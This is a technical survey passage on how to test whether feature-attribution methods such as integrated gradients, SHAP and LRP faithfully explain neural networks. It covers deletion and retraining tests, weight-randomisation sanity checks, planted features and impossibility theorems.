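In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and a network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. Networks trained from scratch on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered photographs still contained most of the information needed to recognise the objects, but the original network could not use it.

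The order of removal can make comparisons between attribution methods unfair, because the damage depends on which pixels are removed and what replaces them. Researchers have tried three main remedies: retraining the network, training it beforehand on damaged inputs, and making the damaged input look natural.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues call their remedy ROAR, for "remove and retrain". For each attribution method, they calculated a heatmap for every training and test picture, replaced the highest-scored pixels with the average colour, and trained a new network on the altered pictures. The better the heatmaps, the lower the new network's accuracy should be. They tested 18 methods and variants on three datasets at five levels of removal, and trained five networks for each combination, 1,350 in total.

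In the ROAR experiments, removing the pixels that integrated gradients scored highest reduced accuracy less than removing random pixels, and the same was true of the plain gradient. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found something similar on small photographs, where retrained networks kept their accuracy until 70% of the pixels chosen by integrated gradients or Deep SHAP were gone. The only methods that clearly beat random removal in ROAR were VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared. Both compute heatmaps for 15 noisy copies of the picture. VarGrad then takes the variance of the heatmaps, and SmoothGrad-Squared averages their squares.

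However, ROAR has a bias that could explain much of this. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so a new network can fill in scattered gaps from the pixels around them. Integrated gradients produces speckled heatmaps, so removing the pixels it highlights leaves such gaps. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) compared two ways of removing half of each picture in a set of bird photographs, both without using any information about the network. Accuracy after retraining was 71% when they removed scattered pixels and 28% when they removed a single rectangle.

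They then blurred the heatmaps from several attribution methods. Blurring cannot add information about the network, because it uses only the heatmap. Yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. ROAD, a later version of the test, addresses another flaw in ROAR, where the shape of the removed area can reveal the class. Blurring also improved 78 of 81 ROAD scores.

A more basic problem is that ROAR tests a different network from the one being explained. Song and colleagues give the example of two-pixel images, each labeled with the value of its first pixel. If a badly trained model relies on the second pixel, a faithful attribution will highlight that pixel. But a new network trained without the second pixel can still learn the label perfectly from the first, so the attribution gets the worst possible score. A rule that always highlights the first pixel gets the best score, even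 though it doesn't depend on the model.

The same problem affects the artificial example that Hooker and colleagues use to argue for retraining. They trained a linear model on 16 features, only four of which carried any information about the label, and removed the other 12 first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it fell only once they began removing the four informative features. They conclude that the ordinary deletion test gave a good score to a completely wrong ranking. But all 16 features also shared a common source of noise, about ten times as strong as the signal. A linear model can use the 12 uninformative features to subtract that noise from the other four, so it does depend on them. The ordinary test therefore correctly showed that the model used these 12 features, while ROAR correctly showed that they carried no information about the label.

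### Fine-tuning on damaged inputs

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani et al., 2024) briefly fine-tunes the network on inputs with random parts missing, so that inputs with gaps are no longer unlike its training data. One round of fine-tuning serves all attribution methods, which takes much less compute than ROAR, and because the gaps are random, they cannot reveal the class. The test then removes a random selection of the highest-scored features, never exceeding the share of the input removed during fine-tuning.

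To check the test, they took an existing attribution method and mixed increasing amounts of random noise into its scores. More noise should make an attribution less faithful, so they knew the correct order of the six versions in advance. The table shows how well each test recovered that order by removing the highest-scored pixels, where 1 is the correct order and −1 is the exact reverse. Grad-CAM makes coarse heatmaps from a network's later layers.

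| Test | SmoothGrad-Squared, CIFAR-100 | Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | Grad-CAM, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 0.68 | −0.81 | 0.97 |
| ROAR | 0.66 | −0.99 | −0.63 |
| Random partial removal, no fine-tuning | 1.00 | −0.20 | 1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

On CIFAR-100, ordinary deletion and ROAR both rated noisy versions of Grad-CAM above the original. F-Fidelity did much better but still made mistakes there. In the other two columns, removing only some of the top features without fine-tuning worked just as well. All four tests recovered the correct order when they removed the lowest-scored pixels instead, so the problem mainly affects tests that remove the highest-scored pixels.

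This is good evidence that F-Fidelity can detect noise, but weaker evidence that it can rank two reasonable methods, such as integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, whose heatmaps differ in less obvious ways. Like ROAR, F-Fidelity also scores a network whose weights have changed, though only slightly.

One way to avoid that last problem is to fine-tune the model before anyone uses it, so that the model people test is also the one they rely on. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) did this with RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, by hiding random words during fine-tuning, and accuracy did not fall on any of 16 datasets. This seems the cleanest solution where it is possible, but it doesn't help explain a model that is already in use.

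### Choosing what to put in the gap

The third remedy is to fill the gap with something realistic, for example by using a generative model to paint over the removed part of a photograph. *Back to the Baseline* explains why this can fail, using a network that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful heatmap gives the snow a high score, so the test removes the snow first. But the rest of the photograph shows a dog outdoors in winter, so the generative model paints in more snow. The output stays high and the faithful heatmap looks wrong. If the test removes the dog instead, the generative model replaces it with snow, which adds evidence for "husky".

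Simpler fill-ins also have problems. *Back to the Baseline* ran the deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods with over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, filling the gaps with single colours, noise, shuffled pixels and other replacements. The ranking changed greatly with the fill-in, so a researcher could make a favourite method look good by choosing the fill-in that suited it. Choosing a fill-in is much like choosing a baseline for the attribution itself.

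The paper also proves that this happens in linear models, which no retraining or fine-tuning could fix. The earlier investment example, with weights of 1.05 and 10, shows why. Replacing a feature with zero lowers the prediction by $105,000 for the first investment and $10,000 for the second, so methods that rank features by weight times value, such as gradient × input and integrated gradients, score better. If the test instead adds the same random amount to a feature, say $100, the prediction changes by $105 for the first and $1,000 for the second, so the plain gradient scores better.

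Insertion gave a more stable ranking of the methods than deletion, but this may only be because the insertion test starts from the same empty picture for every method. Because of that starting point, about 80% of the insertion score came from pictures very unlike the training data, while the deletion score came mostly from pictures that were still fairly normal.

Each existing fill-in either removed too little information or made the image unlike those the network was trained on. *Back to the Baseline* proposes a new fill-in, an image optimised so that the network's second-to-last layer outputs zeros. This achieved a better trade-off, but it has to be made separately for each network.

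### Random words as controls

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, accept that removal damages the input and compare each attribution with random choices that do similar damage. Their test keeps the 20% of tokens with the highest scores, removes the rest, and measures how much of the prediction survives:

score retention = [F(kept tokens) − F(empty input)] / [F(full input) − F(empty input)]

Their example is the movie sentence above, where the probability is 78% with all the words, 72% with only the two highlighted words, and 50% with an empty input. The retention is therefore (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79, so the two words preserve 79% of the signal.

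On its own, 0.79 is hard to judge because two random words might do just as well, so the test repeats the calculation with 50 random sets of the same size. If the highlighted words beat 46 of them, the win rate is 92%. An attribution no better than chance has a win rate of about 50%.

Basu and Chakraborty also removed words in two ways. Deletion makes the text unnaturally short. Replacement fills the gaps with text from other examples, after filtering out words that indicate the label. They tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks, using 500 examples each, and on sentiment data in six other languages.

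They scored tokens by attention weights and by gradients, so the main results are not direct evidence about LRP, DeepLIFT, integrated gradients or SHAP. Because of its memory use on the larger models, they tried integrated gradients only on BERT, where none of its results on five datasets were significantly better than chance.

The table shows some of the English win rates. In e-SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

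| Model and task | Scores | Win rate with deletion | Win rate with replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, e-SNLI | Attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama-3.2, e-SNLI | Gradient | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, e-SNLI | Attention | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama-3.2, IMDB | Attention | 71.3% | 91.8% |

For Llama-3.2 on e-SNLI, deletion makes attention look slightly better than the gradient, while replacement makes it look worse than random words. A study that used only one of these methods would have missed the disagreement. On IMDB film reviews, replacement gave attention a higher win rate than deletion did, perhaps because deleting 80% of a long review leaves little that resembles a review.

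The drop from 86.4% to 42.6% was the largest on the short texts. Across 21 comparisons of attention on those texts, the median gap between the two ways of removing words was only 1.7 percentage points. The choice usually matters little, but nobody can tell in advance when it will matter a lot. Replacement can also distort the result, because the new text may carry evidence of its own. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting results from both methods and trusting them more when they agree, which seems sensible.

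Win rates can also depend on the share of tokens kept and the wording of the prompt. For GPT-2 on German text, attention's win rate rose from 47.2% to 66.6% as the share of tokens kept went from 10% to 50%. On e-SNLI, rewording the prompt raised GPT-2's gradient win rate from 14.7% to 68.6%.

These results seem to conflict with those of Zheng and colleagues, who found that ordinary deletion was good enough for text classifiers. However, the two tests differ in difficulty, because ranking increasingly noisy copies of one attribution is easier than deciding whether an attribution beats random words. Zheng and colleagues also used much smaller classifiers trained for each task.

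### Worse than random

Under deletion, 18 of the 56 English combinations of model, task and scoring method had a win rate below 50%, and 14 of those 18 used gradients. In one case, the gradient method selected "a" but none of the adjectives in the sentence about the gorgeous movie, and that selection lost to every random set under both ways of removing words. Earlier benchmarks such as *ERASER* had no random controls, so they could not have detected this.

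"Anti-faithful", Basu and Chakraborty's term for such attributions, is too strong for many of the 18. Only two had win rates below 40%. A win rate of 34.2% elsewhere in the study has a 95% confidence interval of ±5.5 points, and nine of the 18 are within 5.5 points of 50%. Those nine may be no worse than chance, which is still a poor result for an explanation but is different from pointing readers to the wrong words.

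The study also compared win rates with plausibility, measured by overlap with the words that people had marked as reasons for the answers in e-SNLI. For GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral, the correlation between the two was between -0.04 and 0.04, so an attribution that matched human reasons was no more likely to pass the test. This fits the distinction that Jacovi and Goldberg drew between faithfulness and plausibility, but the comparison covers only one task and three of the seven models. GPT-2 also answered only 31% to 34% of the e-SNLI questions correctly in the study's prompt experiments, about what guessing would achieve with three options. There is little reason to expect a model that is guessing to rely on the words that justify the right answer.

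### What a good deletion score establishes

If removing an attribution's highest-scored features changes the model's output clearly more than removing random ones, and this holds for more than one way of replacing what was removed, those top features as a group probably affect the output on that input. Many attributions fail this test.

Deletion tests do not establish that the individual scores are right. They use only the order of the features, so changing the scores without changing the order makes no difference. They can also give the same result for attributions that disagree completely. For min(x1, x2) at (1, 3), setting either feature to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the curve is the same whichever feature is removed first. The attributions (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) therefore all get the same deletion score. Insertion tests cannot distinguish them either, because the output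 stays at 0 until both features are present. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value disagree about how to divide credit for a joint effect, and removing features in order shows only that the effect is joint.

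## Testing faithfulness with randomised models and planted features

Deletion tests alter the input, and the network may react to the damage rather than to the missing evidence. Researchers can avoid this by altering the network instead, or by building data and networks where they already know which features matter.

### Randomising the weights

If a heatmap explains what a network has learned, it should change when someone replaces the network's weights with random numbers. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into three tests:

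- **Cascading randomisation** resets the top layer's weights to random values, then the top two layers' weights, and so on down to the input.
- **Independent randomisation** resets one layer at a time and leaves the others as trained.
- **Label shuffling** trains a second network on the same pictures with randomly reassigned labels. That network can only memorise its training pictures, so it does no better than chance on new ones.

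Four measures compared the heatmaps before and after each change. Two were rank correlations, one using the signed scores and the other using their absolute values. The third, SSIM, compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches in two pictures, and the fourth compares the direction of edges.

| Method | Effect of randomising the network |
|---|---|
| Gradient, Grad-CAM | The heatmap changes |
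| Guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | The heatmap hardly changes |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | The signs change, but the outline of the object remains |

Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients, produced heatmaps much like those of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no network. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) later found a bug in the code that had kept these heatmaps identical even when the early layers were random. But guided backpropagation still failed in their corrected version, because randomising the last layer left the heatmap the same.

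The result for integrated gradients depends on the measure. The correlation between signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but the correlation between absolute scores stayed high, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several more randomisation steps. The outline persists because the method multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which does not depend on the weights. For the same reason, a handwritten digit stands out from its black background in any network.

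In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) removed this multiplier, and the SSIM between the heatmaps dropped to almost half. When BERT classified film reviews, the integrated gradients scores changed after randomisation with or without the multiplier. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers, and adding up the scores over that list seems to cancel the multiplier's effect. The outline that survives randomisation is therefore mostly a problem with images.

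### Why positive-only rules converge

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf found that several versions of LRP also fail. For one photograph, the positive-only rule gave almost the same heatmap for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel".

The positive-only rule divides each neuron's relevance into shares that are never negative and add up to 1. Each layer therefore mixes the relevance a little more, and after enough layers it hardly matters where the relevance started. For example, suppose neuron A sends 0.7 of its relevance to the first neuron below and 0.3 to the second, while neuron B sends 0.4 and 0.6. If every layer uses the same shares, the relevance spreads like this:

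| Layers passed | All relevance starts at A | All relevance starts at B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) |

Each layer shrinks the difference between the two columns to 30% of its previous size. After ten layers it is less than 0.00001, so if A stands for "cat" and B for "dog", the two classes have practically the same heatmap.

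Sixt and colleagues prove a general version of this. Each layer's shares form a matrix with no negative entries, and under mild conditions the product of many such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1. Such a matrix turns every input into a multiple of the same vector, so the later layers can change only the overall scale or sign of the heatmap's values. Differences in scale disappear when software rescales the colours.

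Negative shares can prevent this. Suppose A sends 2 and −1 while B sends −1 and 2, which the basic rule allows. The results are (2, −1) and (−1, 2) after one layer and (5, −4) and (−4, 5) after two, so the difference grows instead of shrinking.

To measure convergence in real networks, Sixt and colleagues started with two random sets of relevance in an upper layer, passed both down, and compared their directions at the bottom. They used 200 ImageNet photographs with VGG-16 and ResNet-50:

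| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| LRP, basic rule | Does not converge, because it is equivalent to gradient × input |
| LRP, positive-only rule, and deep Taylor decomposition | Converge |
| LRP, alpha-beta rule, α = 2, β = 1 in the later notation | Converges |
| LRP, alpha-beta rule, α = 5, β = 4 | Converges less on VGG-16, but gives noisy heatmaps |
| LRP, basic rule in fully connected layers and alpha-beta rule in convolutional layers | On VGG-16, later layers affect only the coarse pattern; on ResNet-50, it still converges |
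| DeepLIFT | Does not converge |
| DeepLIFT with positive and negative relevance kept apart | Converges |

DeepLIFT avoids convergence because negative weights turn positive relevance negative and negative relevance positive. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, positive and negative relevance each passed through a separate chain of non-negative matrices, and the method converged. Practitioners combine different LRP rules partly to avoid identical heatmaps, but this reduces the problem without eliminating it. By the same argument, the gamma rule should come closer to converging as γ grows.

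*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes instead that these heatmaps show the information the network used rather than a score for each feature. Sixt and colleagues accept that ignoring the later layers may do little harm in some applications, such as brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, where small local details are predictive. But a heatmap that is the same for "cat" and "dog" cannot explain why the network chose one over the other.

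### Objections to the randomisation tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the results depend on the task. An ordinary picture of a digit contains only the digit. A trained network should use it, and a random network may respond to it too, so similar heatmaps from the two networks are weak evidence about the attribution method.

They designed tasks in which the right heatmap would look different. In one, they placed two ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network but both photographs for a random one. It also gave sensible heatmaps when they added shapes to digits and trained one network to recognise the shape and another to recognise the digit.

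These examples show that guided backpropagation depends on the network, but not that it depends on every layer. Training changes the lower layers as well as the upper ones, so a method that ignores the upper layers could still give different heatmaps for a trained and a random network.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to how the test measures similarity. Several of them had helped introduce LRP. They point out that SSIM includes the factor:

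(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_AB is the covariance of the two heatmaps within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and C is 0.01, two identical heatmaps score 1. Two heatmaps of unrelated noise have a covariance of 0 and score about 0.005, which is an excellent result on this test, so a noisy method can beat a more informative one.

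Their other objection is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above can use it, so a faithful heatmap should give the lake a low score before and after randomisation. Some networks, such as ResNets, also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of such a network, the logits stayed clearly correlated with the originals, so a faithful heatmap should not change much either.

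They also found that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP beat the gradient and integrated gradients in a deletion test on 1,000 photographs. This is weaker evidence than it seems. Most ImageNet photographs show a single object, so a heatmap that outlines the object can do well even if it would be the same for every class.

Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether a heatmap responds to randomisation, but should not be used to rank the methods that pass. This seems right, but their objections do not weaken the evidence against the positive-only rule, because the near-identical heatmaps for cat and dog came from one network with its weights unchanged.

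Passing the test shows only that an attribution depends on the model. Suppose someone reverses the sign of every score in a gradient heatmap. The new heatmap changes under randomisation exactly as much as the original, but it shows evidence for the class as evidence against it.

### Planted features

To test whether an attribution is correct, researchers need a case where they know the answer. They can plant a feature in the training data, as Shrikumar and colleagues did with DNA motifs, and check whether the attribution finds it. But it is hard to make sure that the network uses the planted feature. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) introduced an early benchmark of this kind, built from data and models with known relative feature importance. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) object in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*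 that a network in such a benchmark could classify the backgrounds perfectly without using the objects planted in front of them.

To remove the other evidence, they took photographs of two similar bird species, assigned the labels at random, and then altered part of every picture that had been given one of the labels. The alteration was a blur, a change in brightness or hue, noise, or a watermark. The birds no longer predicted the labels, so a network could beat chance only by detecting the alteration. Of 100 networks, 70 reached more than 95% accuracy on new pictures.

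A good attribution should put nearly all of its score, ignoring signs, in the altered area. SHAP did best, with an average of 69%, ahead of the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and LIME. But an even heatmap would have scored 40%, because the altered area covered that much of the picture on average. Heatmaps often located a watermark better when it was present than when its absence was the reason for the prediction, so a reader could easily misunderstand why the network chose the unmarked class.

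Zhou and colleagues tried the same idea on text by changing every article in a beer review to "the" for one label and "a" for the other. Nothing else in the text predicted the label, and the network was over 97% accurate. Yet articles received only 8.6% of the attention weight, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words.

The picture test may be slightly too strict, because a network might compare part of a photograph with its surroundings to tell whether that part is unusually bright. A faithful attribution would then give the surroundings some credit, even though they don't predict the label by themselves.

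Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, trained a network on pictures with relevant objects in the centre and at the edge. It reached 100% training accuracy without using the objects in the centre, which shows that even perfect accuracy does not reveal what a network uses. They therefore designed networks and set every weight by hand. One has 17 layers, counts the pixels of certain colours, and outputs the most common colour.

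Integrated gradients failed the test with a black baseline but passed when the baseline was the pictures' actual background, a very dark grey. Deep SHAP found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. These results are informative because the correct attributions are known exactly, although a network that responds only to exact colour values is unlike most trained networks.

Zhang and colleagues also used the hand-built network to check deletion and insertion tests. They measured the correlation between each test's ranking of attribution methods and the correct ranking (1 means full agreement). The correlation was 0.61 for deletion and 0.42 for insertion. When they made the network respond unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, as trained networks often do, the correlations fell to 0.47 and 0.02. This supports the objection that damaged inputs can distort these tests.

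### Features that only cancel noise

A suppressor variable contains no information about the answer by itself, but a model can use it to remove noise from another feature, as with the 12 uninformative features in Hooker and colleagues' example. In a simpler case, one microphone records a signal and a hum, and a second records only the hum.

Suppose the signal is 1 or −1 and the hum is −2, 0 or 2, all with equal chances:

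- x1 = signal + hum
- x2 = hum
- model output = x1 − x2 = signal

Someone who guesses the signal from x1 alone is right two thirds of the time. With x2 alone they are right half the time, which is no better than chance, but with both they are always right.

Now take a signal of 1 and a hum of −2, so that x1 = −1 and x2 = −2. The output is −1 + 2 = 1. The zero baseline is also the average input, and the methods give these scores:

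| Method | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Gradient × input, LRP basic rule, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, marginal SHAP | −1 | 2 |
| Conditional SHAP | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Covariance with the output | 1 | 0 |

Most of the methods give the hum a score of 2 and the only informative feature a negative score. Conditional SHAP also credits the hum. An x1 of −1 is equally likely with either signal, so neither feature alone changes the expected output here, and the two share the credit for their joint effect.

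The last row comes from the pattern method, a correction that measures how each feature varies with the model's output across the data. The hum is unrelated to the signal, so its covariance with the output is 0. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* used this correction to interpret a model that made predictions from brain connections.

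In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues propose that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically related to the answer. They derive formulas for a similar two-feature problem and find that most of the methods they study credit the suppressor. The deletion test also credits it, because removing the hum makes the model worse. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) reports the same failure in simulations with SHAP, LRP and deep Taylor decomposition.

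This is a failure only if the goal is to learn about the data rather than the model. The model uses x2, so a faithful attribution should give x2 a nonzero score. The pattern method avoids crediting x2, but it can credit a feature that the model ignores. If a third microphone recorded the clean signal and the model did not use that microphone, its recording would still have a covariance of 1 with the output.

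### The watermark study

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether heatmaps reveal that a network has learned to rely on a watermark. They used a translucent logo as the watermark and trained convolutional networks on three versions of a set of cat and dog photographs. The watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first version, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third.

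The table shows how well the networks distinguished dogs from cats. Each score is the chance that a network ranks a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Watermark in training | Tested with watermark mostly on dogs | Tested with watermark on half of each | Tested with no watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| On half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
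| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The first group of networks performed worse when the watermark stopped predicting the animal, so they had relied on it. If heatmaps reveal such shortcuts, they should have scored the watermark much higher for these networks than for the second group.

The attribution scores barely depended on whether the network had learned to rely on the watermark. Clark and colleagues divided the average absolute score inside the watermark's area by the average over the whole picture. This ratio was about 1 without the watermark and about 2 with it, in all three groups. The presence of a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the attribution method, but whether the network had learned to rely on it explained only 2% to 3% of the variation between the first two groups. The ratio was highest in the networks that had never seen a watermark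 in training.

The methods were integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP (a version of expected gradients), LRP with the epsilon and alpha-beta rules, and deconvolution, an older relative of guided backpropagation. Clark and colleagues conclude that the scores mostly follow how much something stands out in the picture. As further evidence, they reversed the colour encoding so that bright pixels had low values, and trained new networks. The pictures looked the same, but Gradient SHAP and the epsilon rule now gave the watermark's area less importance when the watermark was there, as did integrated gradients in the first two groups. This fits how all three methods depend on the pixel values themselves.

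Defenders of attribution methods can reply that a network may react to a watermark it was never trained on. The third group did worse on watermarked pictures, so a faithful heatmap should give the watermark some score. The second group may also have processed the watermark to subtract it from the animal behind it, which would make the watermark a suppressor.

The study also used absolute scores. If the watermark's pixels had effects of +5 and −5, they would cancel in the output but count as 10 in the ratio. If a network treats the watermark as evidence of a dog, the watermark's signed scores for "dog" should have a positive total, which the study's ratio cannot show. Keeping or dropping the signs also changed the result when Adebayo and colleagues tested integrated gradients on randomised networks.

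The choice of baseline matters too. If the baseline were the same photograph without the watermark, integrated gradients would give every pixel outside the watermark a score of 0. The remaining scores would add up to the watermark's exact effect on the output, which should differ between the first two groups. But this only helps someone who already suspects the watermark and can remove it.

The study also tested only one standard type of convolutional network, on small pictures and with each method's default settings. It did not test DeepLIFT, Kernel SHAP, transformers or text. Its conclusion that the model plays only a minor role in the scores therefore seems too broad.

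The practical warning still holds for the way people usually read heatmaps. In a well-known earlier case, LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses, and the network had learned to use it. In the cat and dog networks, however, heatmaps could highlight a watermark just as strongly when it did not predict the label. Testing those networks on pictures with and without the watermark easily showed whether they had learned from data where it predicted the label, but the heatmaps barely showed the difference.

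## What a correct attribution does not reveal about the model

Faithfulness tests check the scores for errors, but people can also draw wrong conclusions from correct scores. Below, we assume that the scores are exact and that everyone agrees on the baseline.

Lundberg and Lee used a simple sickness score to compare SHAP with people's own explanations. The score is 0 for a patient with no symptoms, 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, and 2 for a patient with both. For a patient with both, the Shapley values are:

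| Order of arrival | Contribution of fever | Contribution of cough |
|---|---|---|
| Fever, then cough | 5 | −3 |
| Cough, then fever | −3 | 5 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

The attributions for fever and cough, +1 each, correctly add up to the sickness score of 2. But removing either symptom alone would raise the score to 5. Someone who reads +1 as "this symptom is raising the score" would wrongly expect the score to fall if the symptom were removed.

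The cause is an interaction, which means the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. A fever adds 5 if there is no cough and subtracts 3 if there is one. The Shapley value averages these two effects, so the reader sees neither. A second model that gave one point per symptom would also produce Shapley values of 1 and 1, so the reader could not tell from the attribution which model produced it. Yet in the second model, removing the fever would lower the score from 2 to 1.

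When Lundberg and Lee asked people to divide the credit in this example and a similar one, their answers agreed much better with SHAP than with other methods. This suggests that people find the Shapley division fair, but not that it helps them predict what the model will do.

### The same score with opposite slopes

A single feature can cause the same problem without any interaction. Take a baseline of 0, an input of 1 and two functions:

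- f(x) = x
- g(x) = 3x − 2x²

Both functions go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so every complete method gives x a score of 1 for both. But f has a slope of 1 everywhere, while the slope of g is 3 − 4x, which is −1 at the input. Raising x to 1.1 therefore raises f to 1.1 but lowers g to 0.88. The score does not reflect that g peaks at x = 0.75 and then falls, because completeness fixes only the net change between the baseline and the input.

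*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem affects any attribution method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the output responds when one feature changes by up to some amount δ. The user sees only the attribution and applies a rule to it, such as "if the score is positive, raising the feature raises the output". Sensitivity and specificity measure how often the rule is right for each of the two possible answers, in both cases for the least favourable model. For every rule:

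sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Flipping a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

Two conditions must hold. First, part of the baseline must lie outside the range of changes the user is asking about, which is normally true of a black image or a set of training examples. Second, the class of possible models must include functions that behave in any chosen way inside that range and consist of a few linear pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this second condition.

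The proof uses a model that depends on only one feature. Completeness and linearity imply that this feature's score equals the model's output at the input minus its average output over the baseline. One can choose any behaviour near the input, then change the function further away until the baseline average gives any desired score. So for any score, there is one model whose output rises with the feature near the input and another whose output falls.

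Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two common tasks. The first is recourse, where someone wants to know whether to raise or lower a feature to get a better outcome, such as a loan. The second is finding spurious features, which means checking whether the output responds to something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. A Shapley value near zero does not show that a feature has no effect, although a study of clinical trials they cite interpreted such values that way when it concluded that certain eligibility rules did not affect the survival results. If the sickness score for both symptoms were 0 instead of 2, both Shapley values would be 0, but removing either symptom would still change the output by 5.

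They also give a result for the average model instead of the worst one. For functions of the form axⁿ − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, they state that the attribution and the slope have opposite signs 25% to 50% of the time if xⁿ averages between 1/2 and 1 over the baseline. This is true if the baseline inputs themselves average 0, a condition they omit. For ax² − x, a baseline split evenly between −0.8 and 0.8 gives the two opposite signs 31% of the time. A baseline of 0.8 alone does so only about 2% of the time, because it is close enough to the input that the attribution measures nearly the same thing as the slope.

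### Asking the model directly

Changing a feature and running the model again shows what happens when that feature changes. For the sickness score, two extra runs are enough. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient is also reliable for very small changes, and it distinguishes f from g.

One proposed test for spurious features tries random values of the suspected features and checks whether the output ever changes. This never produces a false alarm, and if there is a limit on how steeply the output can change, the chance of missing a real effect shrinks with every run. For example, a user may want to know whether changing ten pixels by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%. If the slope is never more than 1, about 20,000 runs will detect such an effect at least 90% of the time.

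That is a lot of computation for ten pixels, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features. But this guarantee is for the worst case. Testing one suspected watermark, as with the cat and dog photographs, takes only two runs per picture. An attribution may still help the user decide what to test.

### A relevant feature with a score of zero

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, argue that SHAP scores can mislead people about which features matter at all. One of their examples has two features that are each 0 or 1:

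- If x1 = 1, the output is 1, whatever x2 is.
- If x1 = 0, the output is −0.5 when x2 = 0 and 1.5 when x2 = 1.

At the input (1, 1), the value of x1 guarantees an output of 1, so changing x2 has no effect. Létoffé and colleagues call a feature relevant if it belongs to a set of features that guarantees the prediction and from which no feature can be dropped without losing that guarantee. Here x1 is relevant and x2 is not.

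SHAP suggests the opposite. The table shows SHAP's value function, with all four inputs equally likely, next to the replacement that Létoffé and colleagues propose. The replacement is 1 if the known features guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise.

| Known features | SHAP: average output | Proposed: is the prediction guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 1.25 | 0 |
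| Both | 1 | 1 |

With SHAP, x1 contributes 0.25 if it is added first and −0.25 if it is added second, so its average score is 0. x2 contributes 0.5 if it is added first and 0 if it is added second, so its average score is 0.25. With the proposed value function, x1 contributes 1 in either order and x2 contributes nothing, so the scores are (1, 0). The researchers give similar examples for continuous functions, so the problem also occurs in models without jumps.

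The calculation is correct, but whether it shows a flaw in SHAP depends on what you want to know. SHAP explains why the output is 1 instead of the average of 0.75, and learning that x2 = 1 does raise the expected output. A score of 0 does not mean that the feature doesn't matter.

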